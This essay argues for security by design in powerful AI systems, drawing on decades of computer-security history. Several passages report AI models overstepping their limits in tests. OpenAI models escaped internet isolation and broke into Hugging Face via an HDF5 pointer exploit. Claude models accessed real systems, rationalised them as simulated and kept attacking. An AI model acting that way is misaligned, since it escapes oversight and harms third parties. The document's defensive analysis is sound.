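# Security by Design for Powerful AI Systems: What Cybersecurity Has Learned and Whether AI Developers Can Adopt It as a Norm

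## What has to be secured in a powerful AI system

Security by design means planning a system's defenses before its architecture is fixed, and building it accordingly. The opposite, afterthought security, adds protection to a system whose architecture took shape without regard to attackers. Some researchers in AI safety and computer security want security by design to become a norm among the companies that develop powerful AI, meaning a rule that each company follows because it sees the others follow it and believes they expect it to do the same. Their main reason is the history of ordinary computing, where security was mostly an afterthought. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a workshop of the non-profit Foresight Institute, noted that a multi-trillion-dollar ecosystem already rests on computer foundations that nobody can properly secure, and that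 political support for rebuilding them is unlikely. AI systems are newer, and much of their design is still open, though that may be changing. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), complained that AI engineers already skip standard security practices and leave the repairs for later.

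A powerful AI system today is usually a large language model plus the software and hardware around it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model answers questions and follows instructions well. The developer then runs the model on data-centre hardware, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. An agent is a model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, a browser or a command line.

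### What needs protecting

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what is secret), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the owner can use it when needed). The Paris Peace Forum (2026) extends these principles to AI and names model weights and training infrastructure among the assets to protect.

The weights are the most concentrated of these assets. Anyone who copies the weights file has the model, and can run it without the developer's filters or retrain it for other purposes. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful attack on an AI system can give an attacker the trained model and its algorithms. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its weights are not secret, but users still need to know that their copy is the one the developer released.

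A competitor can also acquire a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. This doesn't require access to the weights, so securing the weights file would not prevent it. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI that AI companies based in China distill leading American models.

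Training data and training code also have to be secured. The data may be private, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a finished model's answers. Lai and Spring conclude that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to any model as tightly as access to the data behind it. An attacker who secretly adds chosen examples to the data, or edits the code, can also change the behaviour of every model trained with them.

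The model's behaviour also needs protection, and an attacker may need only text to change it. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. If the model is an agent, an attacker who steers it can use every account and tool it has access to, such as a mailbox or a payment card.

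Powerful AI systems also depend on ordinary software and hardware. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker can change a model's output without attacking the model itself, by breaking into the system it runs on with methods that attackers have practised for years. Loading a model can also be risky, since some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Hardware is even harder to secure. According to Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, securing it requires trusted manufacturing and a secure chain of custody, and an attacker could get in at any stage of the supply chain. They called many systems now in use "not only insecure, but insecurable", though they also thought that technical remedies existed and that the obstacle was getting people to adopt them.

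### Who attacks

Criminals want money, and they can sell a model, hold it to ransom or use it themselves. Insiders, meaning employees and contractors, already have access that an outsider would have to gain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that one of its measures was to reduce the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This also helps when someone steals an honest employee's password.

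States have more money and patience than either, and they can work on suppliers and technical standards as well as the target. Duettmann and colleagues cite Bullrun, a government programme to undermine the cryptography on which much of the world's commerce depends. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has drawn up a five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a Financial Times report that puts Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same assessments as placing both companies below level 3.

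Ordinary users who want to misuse a model are a different kind of attacker because they have legitimate accounts. Someone who asks a model to write malware tries to get around its training and the filters the developer runs on its inputs and outputs, without breaking into any system.

Since the summer of 2026, developers have also had to guard against the model itself. That July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find a way to pass the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

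The official definitions in CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) only partly fit this case. It defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system, which describes what the models did. But it defines an attacker as a party with malicious intent, and it is doubtful that a model trying to pass a test has any. Developers can build defences without first settling the question of intent, because a sandbox, an isolated computer for running untrusted programs, has to contain whatever is inside it. Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems alongside the theft of weights.

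### Flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. One of the flaws in the Hugging Face incident involved dataset files in the HDF5 format, which can point to a second file that holds part of their data. OpenAI's models discovered that Hugging Face's servers would follow such a pointer to files unrelated to the dataset.

Vulnerabilities include configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as programming errors, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests through an internet connection that a misconfigured test environment had left open.

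An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The exploit for the HDF5 flaw was a dataset file containing a pointer to the server's own credentials. The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers learn of it. Red Hat's *Explaining Security Lingo* instead applies the term to flaws that become public before a patch is available, and CERT/CC avoids it.

A patch is a change that a developer issues to remove a vulnerability from a system already in use. Here it might be a few lines of code that make the server reject pointers to outside files.

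A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed software vulnerability a number. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, is CVE-2014-0160. The non-profit MITRE runs the catalogue, largely with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. The catalogue nearly collapsed in 2025 when its funding contract was about to run out, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Lai and Spring want AI engineers to adopt similar identifiers for flaws in AI systems.

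The claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning without a threat model, which specifies what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. For example, a simple threat model might require that the weights stay secret from a criminal group that has stolen one employee's password. A company could fully meet that requirement and still lose its weights to a government that has bribed two engineers.

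### Security, reliability and alignment

Flaws can do harm without any attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists well over a dozen official definitions, several of which cover weaknesses that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". Accidents are a matter of reliability, while attacks are a matter of security, and a flaw that hardly matters for reliability can be fatal for security.

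Suppose a system fails disastrously on one input in a billion and receives a million inputs a day from people who are not trying to break it. If their inputs are effectively random, the expected number of failures is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 a day, or about one every two years and nine months, which is excellent for many purposes.

If one input in a billion makes a system fail, an attacker guessing at random a thousand times a second will find it in a million seconds on average, which is less than twelve days. Feedback from the system shortens the search. If the bad input is a particular nine-digit number, and the system's responses reveal whether each digit is correct, the attacker needs at most ten tries per digit, or ninety in all. After that, the attacker can make the system fail at will, and so can anyone else who learns the number.

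Backups lose much of their value for the same reason. If two servers are each down for one hour in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for one hour in a million. But an attacker who knows how to bring down either server can bring down both at the same time.

Trained models can fail on rare inputs. Lai and Spring mention inputs that make a car misbehave on a road course or hide an object from security-camera software. An average score on typical test cases gives little idea of which inputs a determined person could find. Searching for flaws in ordinary software has also become much easier. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, shows 17,223 new CVEs in November 2026, against an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that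 can find vulnerabilities on its own. The figures go by publication date, so many of the flaws may be years old, and reporting habits vary between organisations. Even so, the rarity of bad inputs protects a flawed system much less than it did a year earlier.

Alignment concerns whether the system has the right aims. Brundage and colleagues used intent to separate their subject, deliberate attacks, from unintended harm, which they left to the field of AI safety. This division works well enough for many cases. A model's good aims give no protection once a thief has retrained a copy of it, and even perfect server security does not stop a model with bad aims from doing harm.

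Duettmann argued that even an aligned AI would not be dependable if the hardware and software beneath it were flawed. A hacker could sabotage or reprogram it, a bug could interfere with its pursuit of its goals, or the AI could exploit vulnerabilities in its own code. Only the hacker is a security problem in the ordinary sense, since the bug is a matter of reliability. An AI that reprograms itself in dangerous ways or breaks out of confinement may never have been aligned in the first place, though secure hardware and software would limit what it could do.

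Anthropic attributes the incidents there to a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. The testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when evidence of a real internet connection appeared, the models may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing this. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning. The other alignment failure was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to solve an exercise.

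A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated does not seem to fully explain the July break-ins. In a later assessment of that summer's incidents, Anthropic rewrote part of a transcript so that it pointed more plainly to a real environment. Even then, Claude Mythos 5 went ahead with offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented the break-ins without changing the model's willingness to take such actions, and better training might have removed that willingness but would have left the connection open when the next model was tested.

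## What security by design means

Security by design means that a system's builders decide on its defences while they can still change its architecture without redoing the work that depends on it. The architecture is the division of the system into parts, together with the rules about which parts can reach which others. For example, it is easiest to decide whether a test environment will have a route to the internet before anyone builds the rest of it.

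Official definitions focus more on the result. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, a 2023 guide issued jointly with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries, applies the phrase to products built in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers trying to reach devices, data and connected infrastructure. A product might meet this definition in several ways, though the guide also warns manufacturers that they cannot add the necessary work later. MIT Sloan's *What is secure-by-design-AI?* is closer to the older idea, describing a way of developing AI systems that treats security as a foundation of the design and not as an added feature.

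### Penetrate and patch

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the idea of security by design to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The users' programs and data sat in the same main memory, so the operating system had to keep them apart. Universities mostly worried about one program accidentally overwriting another. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the NSA told a conference that military systems had to treat users' programs as hostile, which meant preventing them from reading each other's memory as well as writing to it.

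A task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation produced a classified report on the problem in 1970. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought it listed problems but offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned another study in 1972. The resulting *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. It also said that unless designers planned a system's security from the beginning, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

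Anderson also doubted the value of tiger teams, groups of testers who try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the flaws they find. The results depended heavily on who was on the team. No known team had yet failed to break in, but if one did, the owner would still not know whether the system was secure.

Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, called this cycle of testing and repair the "penetrate and patch treadmill". The tiger teams he served on had found serious weaknesses in every system they tested within hours or days. One organisation put substantial effort into repairing the GCOS operating system, but one team easily got around the repairs. The Multics operating system had the best security design the team had come across. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected all the implementation flaws the team reported, but the team then broke into the new version through a flaw the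 corrections had introduced.

The team also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, in Honeywell's master copy of Multics. It took up fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000. Honeywell distributed it to every Multics installation and could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) considered this kind of sabotage a much more important finding than any individual flaw. It also judged Multics more secure than the systems in use in 2002.

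Schell's case against patching applied even to careful programmers. Most holes came from people overlooking something in a difficult design problem, so the people who wrote the fixes were likely to overlook something too. New testers kept finding holes after earlier teams had found all they could, and an enemy needed only one that the designer had missed. Evaluators judged the flaws in one military system based on GCOS too deep and complex to repair in practice.

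The Anderson panel proposed instead to begin with the threats, write down precisely what the system had to prevent, and design a mechanism to prevent it. This mechanism, which the panel called a reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. Attackers must not be able to tamper with it or go around it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS met none of these requirements. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks switched off, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers kept breaking in.

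The software that does the checking became known as the security kernel. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe it as a shift in design philosophy. Designers would now put security controls in a small, separate system directly on top of the hardware, instead of adding them to existing operating systems as they had before.

### Eight principles for engineers and three for companies

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles. It presented them as lessons of experience because nobody had a method for keeping flaws out of a large general-purpose system. The list was still being taught in 2017, when Levchenko's *Principles* reproduced the original page for a university course on computer security.

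Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Normal use doesn't reveal improper ways into a system, because ordinary users don't try them. Someone has to find them by reading the code line by line and examining the hardware, which is practical only if there isn't much of either.

Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system will probably shut out someone who should have access, and that person will complain. If the system instead allows access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake lets in someone who should be kept out, possibly without anyone complaining. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* compares this principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

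Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Schell's team exploited a similar shortcut in Multics. A user could change a request after Multics had checked it, and Multics would carry out the changed version.

Open design means that security should depend on keeping keys and passwords secret, not on keeping the design secret. Keys are easier to protect, and outsiders can review an open design without weakening it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

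Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where feasible, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit after misuse.

Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because information can leak from one to another through whatever they share. GCOS, for example, copied part of its password list into main memory to check a login, and left the copy where users could print it. The last principle, psychological acceptability, is that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If an office demands a new twenty-character password every week, people will soon write their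 passwords on sticky notes.

CISA's three principles concern the companies that employ the engineers. The first is that a manufacturer should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes, judging itself by what happens to customers rather than by how much it spends. CISA objects in particular to hardening guides, long instructions that leave customers to make a product safe at their own expense. The second is that the manufacturer should embrace "radical transparency and accountability", for instance by publishing complete and accurate CVE records. CISA warns against holding a high number of CVEs against a manufacturer, since it can be a sign of thorough testing. The third is to lead from the top, because senior executives decide whether security takes priority over features and speed to market.

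The guide applies all three principles to makers of AI systems and models. CISA later followed it with a voluntary pledge for software makers. A company could follow all three principles and still choose a poor architecture. The principles give engineers the time and backing to design for security, but engineers still need something like Saltzer and Schroeder's list.

### One program and one file

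Suppose Maria has 20,000 files on her computer and downloads a small program to count the words in one of them, her thesis. The program needs permission to read only that file.

On most desktop computers, the program starts with all of Maria's rights. It can read and change each of her files, which gives it 40,000 permissions when it needs only one. It can usually also send what it reads over the internet. If the program's author is dishonest, or if a specially made document can trigger a flaw in the program, an attacker can do almost anything Maria can.

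The usual access controls don't prevent this. Saltzer and Schroeder define an access control list as a list of the principals with permission to use an object, where a principal is any entity to which the system grants permissions. Each of Maria's files has a list with her name on it. When the word counter tries to open her tax return, the operating system establishes that the program is running for Maria, finds her name on the list and opens the file. The check works as designed, but it cannot distinguish between Maria and a program she just downloaded.

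A capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. In a system built on capabilities, the word counter starts with no tickets. Maria selects her thesis in a window run by the operating system, which then gives the program a ticket to read that file. The program uses the ticket to read the text and displays the word count. It can't read the tax return because it has no ticket for that file and can't make one.

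Without a ticket for the network, the program also has no ordinary way to send the thesis anywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder call this confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data but not release it. Confinement is rarely perfect, because a program can signal to another one by, for example, varying how busy it keeps the processor. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that eliminating such covert channels proved practically infeasible. Tickets can also be difficult to cancel once one program has passed them on to others, whereas Maria can remove a name from a list.

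The example also shows what belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must all work correctly for it to be secure. Suppose Maria wants her other 19,999 files to stay private. On the ordinary desktop, the trusted computing base includes the hardware, the operating system, the word counter and every other program she runs, since any of them could leak the files. With capabilities, she no longer has to trust the word counter. She still has to trust the hardware, the window where she selects files and the part of the operating system that issues and checks tickets. Schell wrote that a typical security kernel offered other programs perhaps ten to twenty small subroutines, and that software outside the kernel could contain bugs or even trap doors without compromising security.

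Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, trace capability-based security to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. They believe that techniques from the 1960s and 1970s would be adequate, with a few exceptions, if society could rebuild its computers on them. That would be hard because existing programs expect to open any of their user's files by name, and many of them would stop working if they needed a capability for each file. Duettmann and colleagues concluded from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Alan Karp that fine-grained least privilege has to be part of the architecture from the start.

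AI agents can have the same problem as the word counter. A user who wants a summary of one email may give the agent the password to the whole mailbox. CaMeL, an agent design described in a later section, uses capabilities to limit what a misled model can do.

### How it differs from related ideas

CISA treats secure defaults as one form of security by design. A product is secure by default if it is safe to use out of the box at no extra charge, like a car that comes with seat belts. But defaults are only settings, so a product can have secure defaults and a flawed design. For example, a manufacturer can ship a badly designed remote-access feature switched off, which protects customers only until they turn it on. A well-designed product can also have insecure defaults, such as a router that ships with "admin" as its password.

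Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers of security. If three layers each fail to stop one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail to stop an attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Suppose all three layers rely on the same login service, and one attack in twenty defeats the service and every layer with it. Each layer can still have an overall failure rate of one in ten, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But together they now fail in at least one attack in twenty, which is at least fifty times as often as before. An attacker who knows about the login service will always choose the attack that defeats it.

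CISA recommends defence in depth as part of security by design, but a company can also add layers of defence to a finished product. Planning the layers in advance mainly helps to make them independent of one another. For example, whether three layers share a login service depends on the system's architecture, which is much easier to change before the system is built.

Security through obscurity relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that some people, especially in military security, disagreed with open design. These critics accepted that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but argued that a secret design makes an attack harder and riskier to attempt because it is more likely to be detected. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy as an extra obstacle. Keeping model weights secret is not security through obscurity, because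 the weights are what the defender wants to protect. A content filter does rely on obscurity if it works only until someone discovers which words it blocks.

Compliance means satisfying the rules a regulator or customer sets. Schell complained that a computer could satisfy all the regulations and "still be highly vulnerable", because the policy of the time listed design features that were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Supporters of one GCOS-based system had assured its future users that it would be secure because the contract required it, but the system turned out to be impossible to secure.

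Companies still need a way to show customers what they have done. *Secure by Design*, a guide from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the industry group SAFECode, covers what software developers should implement and how they can demonstrate conformance. AM 590 The Answer's *CIS, SAFECode Launch Secure by Design Guide* quotes Steve Lipner, SAFECode's executive director and a member of the 1972 Anderson panel, as saying that the guide helps organisations meet the expectations of CISA's initiative and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A checklist like this can be useful evidence of good design if the assessor also asks which attacks the designers had in mind.

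The security mindset is a habit of looking for ways to make things go wrong. *Security Mindset*, a post by a professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, describes how its author taught the habit to software teams. For every story about what a user would do with a new feature, the team had to write at least three about how someone might abuse it. In one example, a customer pays minus $100 and then asks for a refund. People can have this mindset without practicing security by design, which concerns how they build a particular system. Tiger teams, for example, had the mindset but usually arrived after the system was finished.

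### Four hard cases

A useful test of whether a protection was part of the design is whether the builders' expectation of attack changed the rest of the system. If they would have built everything else the same way without the protection, it is an afterthought, even if they planned it from the first day.

A company that launches a product quickly, pays a bounty to anyone who reports a vulnerability, and issues a patch within days is practicing penetrate and patch, not security by design. The bounty may still be worth having. *Security Mindset* recommends bounties, although it guesses that very few substantial pieces of software could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout.

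CISA accepts that existing products can become secure by design over several iterations, and a bug bounty can contribute to that if the company does more than patch. CISA describes manufacturers that fix one place where a program fails to check its input, only for researchers or attackers to find the same weakness elsewhere in the code. If a company instead rebuilds the product so that all input must pass through one well-tested check, the new version would count as secure by design because the company has changed the architecture. A secure way to deliver patches can also count if the designers planned it before launch.

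Refusal training is harder to classify. A developer takes a model that can already explain how to write malware and trains it on examples until it declines such requests. This is security as an afterthought if the developer only began to think about misuse at that stage. The dangerous ability is still in the model's weights, and no separate mechanism checks each request.

Developers can fairly object that they planned the refusal training long before the model was finished. By the test above, the plan counts as security by design if it affected other decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, which tools to connect to the model, and what should happen when a refusal fails. If the developer built everything else as though refusals always worked, the refusal training was still an afterthought, even though it was planned early.

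An input filter planned from the start raises the same problem. *Security Mindset* describes an organisation whose website had a flaw that let text typed by visitors run as code. The author tested the site and reported the same flaw every year, because the organisation kept writing more elaborate filters to catch the latest attack. The proper solution was to encode the text so that a browser would never treat it as code. Such a filter goes against fail-safe defaults because it admits everything nobody has yet thought to prohibit.

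Such a filter can be part of security by design if the rest of the design accounts for the filter's failures, but planning it early is not enough. For example, the designers might let a model read unfiltered web pages only when it has no access to private files or the user's email account. An attack that gets past the filter could then produce a wrong answer, but it couldn't send out anyone's files. A filter that accepts only a narrow format, such as a date or a whole number between 1 and 100, fits the term better, because the designers have decided what the rest of the system will have to handle.

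The last case is software, such as the small operating-system kernel seL4, that has a mathematical proof of its security but runs on unverified hardware. This counts as security by design because the builders decided what the software had to guarantee and designed it so that they could prove it. But the hardware is part of the trusted computing base, so the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Anderson made a similar assumption in 1972, and justified it by saying that hardware faults had rarely affected security on large shared systems. That may be good enough for accidental faults, but it doesn't address an attacker who can alter the chips before delivery.

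Schell went further on a 2013 conference panel, saying that the techniques of the 1980s had produced "bug-free software". *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013), a reply by another panelist, argues that such software is merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protect it by controlling its surroundings. The criticism is fair to the extent that owners rely on locked rooms and restricted connections that no proof covers. A builder can answer it by including those conditions in the threat model, so that a customer with machines in an unlocked office knows that the proof does not apply there.

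## The argument for building security in from the start

The case for security by design in AI relies heavily on the history of ordinary computing. Peterson and colleagues quote testimony that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave to a US Senate subcommittee. Brockman said that engineers had built the internet "with security as an afterthought" and that companies were still paying for it, so AI developers should consider safety, security and ethics as early as possible. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

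1. Developers cannot add some protections later, because too many people have built on the insecure version.
2. Building security in from the start works.
3. Late repair costs more than early prevention.
4. A single failure of a very capable AI system might be unrecoverable, so developers cannot count on learning from their failures.

The conclusion is that developers of powerful AI should decide on its defences before they settle its architecture. The argument fails unless building security in works. The other premises are separate reasons not to wait, and one good reason might be enough.

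### Adding protection later

A protection usually becomes impossible to add later because it would break software that other people have already written. If a new operating system requires a ticket for every file and customers' programs won't run on it, most customers will keep the old one. Peterson and colleagues therefore regarded the obstacle as social, since engineers had long known most of the necessary techniques. They also doubted that a major breach would help. They expected organisations to respond by putting even more effort into established practices that don't work, because anything else would look too experimental for an emergency.

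Peterson and colleagues still saw a way to replace an insecure system gradually, which they called a "genetic takeover", a term from biology. The new system develops inside the old one and works with it, until so many people use the new one that the old one becomes obsolete. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. Building codes in earthquake zones similarly let owners reinforce old buildings during other renovations instead of demolishing them all at once. As of 2017, though, the industry had not widely adopted any of the secure replacements they listed.

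AI has since made some of this work easier. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite GIFLIB, a library for reading GIF images, from C into Rust, a safer language. A Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), gives the details. Google's Gemini model translated the library's roughly 3,000 lines of code, and engineers corrected the places where the new code handled memory wrongly or had to work with C. The team then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files to check that they produced identical images.

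They also ran 200 million automatically generated inputs through the code over six days and found two faults in the original C version. An earlier patch had introduced one, a write outside the proper area of memory, much as the repairs to Multics had introduced a new flaw in the 1970s. When outside researchers reported that flaw publicly, Google's servers were already running the Rust version. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) notes that translations of this kind still need human oversight.

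GIFLIB was a favourable case because it is short and the new version could keep the old interface, so the programs that use it didn't have to change. Requiring a ticket for every file would change the interface. The owners of all the affected programs would then have to accept a rewrite, even if AI could produce one cheaply.

AI developers are now creating interfaces of this kind. If thousands of companies build products that give an agent the password to a whole mailbox, a developer who later wants to limit agents to one message at a time will have to break those products or keep supporting full access.

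The premise is therefore too strong. Developers can add most protections later, given enough time and money. The hardest to add are those that remove something other people's software relies on, so it makes sense to settle those first.

### Android's change of language

Android, Google's phone operating system, has several years of figures on whether prevention works against memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Suppose a program written in C sets aside 100 bytes for a name and receives one that is 150 bytes long. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last 50 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take over the program. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust normally prevent this, either by rejecting the faulty program in advance or by stopping it before it writes past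 the allotted space.

Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in these languages, while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. The table combines figures from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
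| 2025 | – | below 20% |

The shares alone make Android's progress look slightly better than it was. Dividing the counts by the shares suggests that Android had about 290 vulnerabilities of all kinds in 2019, 240 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. Vulnerabilities unrelated to memory safety therefore rose from about 70 to about 150 before falling to about 115. Memory-safe languages don't prevent errors of this kind, such as giving an app a permission it shouldn't have.

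Even so, the number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than four fifths in five years. These were the most dangerous kind of flaw, making up 36% of the vulnerabilities in 2022 but 86% of those Google rated critical.

Google acknowledged in 2022 that the correlation did not prove that the new languages were responsible. Over the same period, it had also introduced tools that catch memory errors and had tested its old code more heavily. It argued that other projects had used these tools without seeing such a large change. This comparison is reasonable, though Google was judging its own programme.

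The flaws declined quickly even though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If vulnerabilities survive for an average of L years and their survival times are exponentially distributed, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/L). With an average of 2.5 years, the figure Google used in a simulation, about 14% are left after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Survival times from a broader study of open-source software give a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to an average of about four years.

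These survival times include only flaws that people have found. If people mostly search new code, old code will look safer than it is, and AI models can now search both. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), compared with about 20 a month in 2022. The total covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show that old memory errors are surfacing, but it is a reason not to assume that old code will keep getting safer at the same rate.

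Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But even if the same Rust code contained five more vulnerabilities, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

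Developers found that one flaw before release. It would probably have been harmless anyway, because Android's memory allocator places forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, and a program that writes into one of them crashes. Vander Stoep cites this as a reason to keep several layers of defence.

Rust's guarantee also depends on the correctness of code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and Rust's standard libraries contain them too. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers found memory-safety bugs in these libraries, including some that ordinary safe code could trigger. After the GIFLIB rewrite, Google removed the sandboxes around its image decoding, which made the slowest requests faster. Bae's findings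 suggest that developers should be cautious about removing sandboxes everywhere.

Android is good evidence that prevention works, but its developers added memory safety to the new parts of a system already on the market rather than building it in from the start.

### A helicopter with a verified kernel

The evidence for seL4, an operating-system kernel, is mathematical proof. In 2009 its builders proved that its C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, does exactly what a formal specification requires. According to the seL4 project, they have since proved that the compiled program matches the C code and that the specification enforces the intended security properties, such as preventing one program from using the kernel's memory to pass secrets to another without permission. The proofs also rule out common programming errors such as the overflow in the 150-byte name example, although some of them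 are available only for certain platforms and configurations, according to seL4's list of proofs.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, used the kernel in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA had a red team (the modern name for a tiger team) attack the original version, which Boeing had designed for safety rather than security. The team gained enough access that it could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

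Engineers then rebuilt the software. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and directed the flight computer, now ran seL4 with two separate partitions, one for all the security-critical code and one for the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux. The researchers proved several properties of the whole system, including memory safety and protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages.

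The red team then installed its own code in the Linux partition, so it started with access that a real attacker would have had to gain. At the end of the programme it attacked the helicopter in flight, and DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 near Mesa, Arizona, on which the safety pilot never touched the controls. The in-flight attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

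An unsuccessful attack proves little by itself, as Anderson had pointed out in 1972. This failure is more convincing because the same programme had begun with a successful attack, and because the proof explains why the later attacks failed. The engineers didn't have to secure Linux or the camera, because they assumed that attackers might take over both and made sure that this wouldn't give the attackers control of the helicopter.

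seL4's own *What the Proofs Assume* lists parts of the kernel that people have reviewed but not proved correct, including its startup code, some hand-written machine instructions and the handling of the processor's caches. The proof also leaves out timing channels. For instance, if a program's memory access is slow because another program has just used the same cache, the delay reveals something about what the other program was doing. seL4 has mechanisms to prevent such leaks, but Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, was still working on part of the proof in November 2025.

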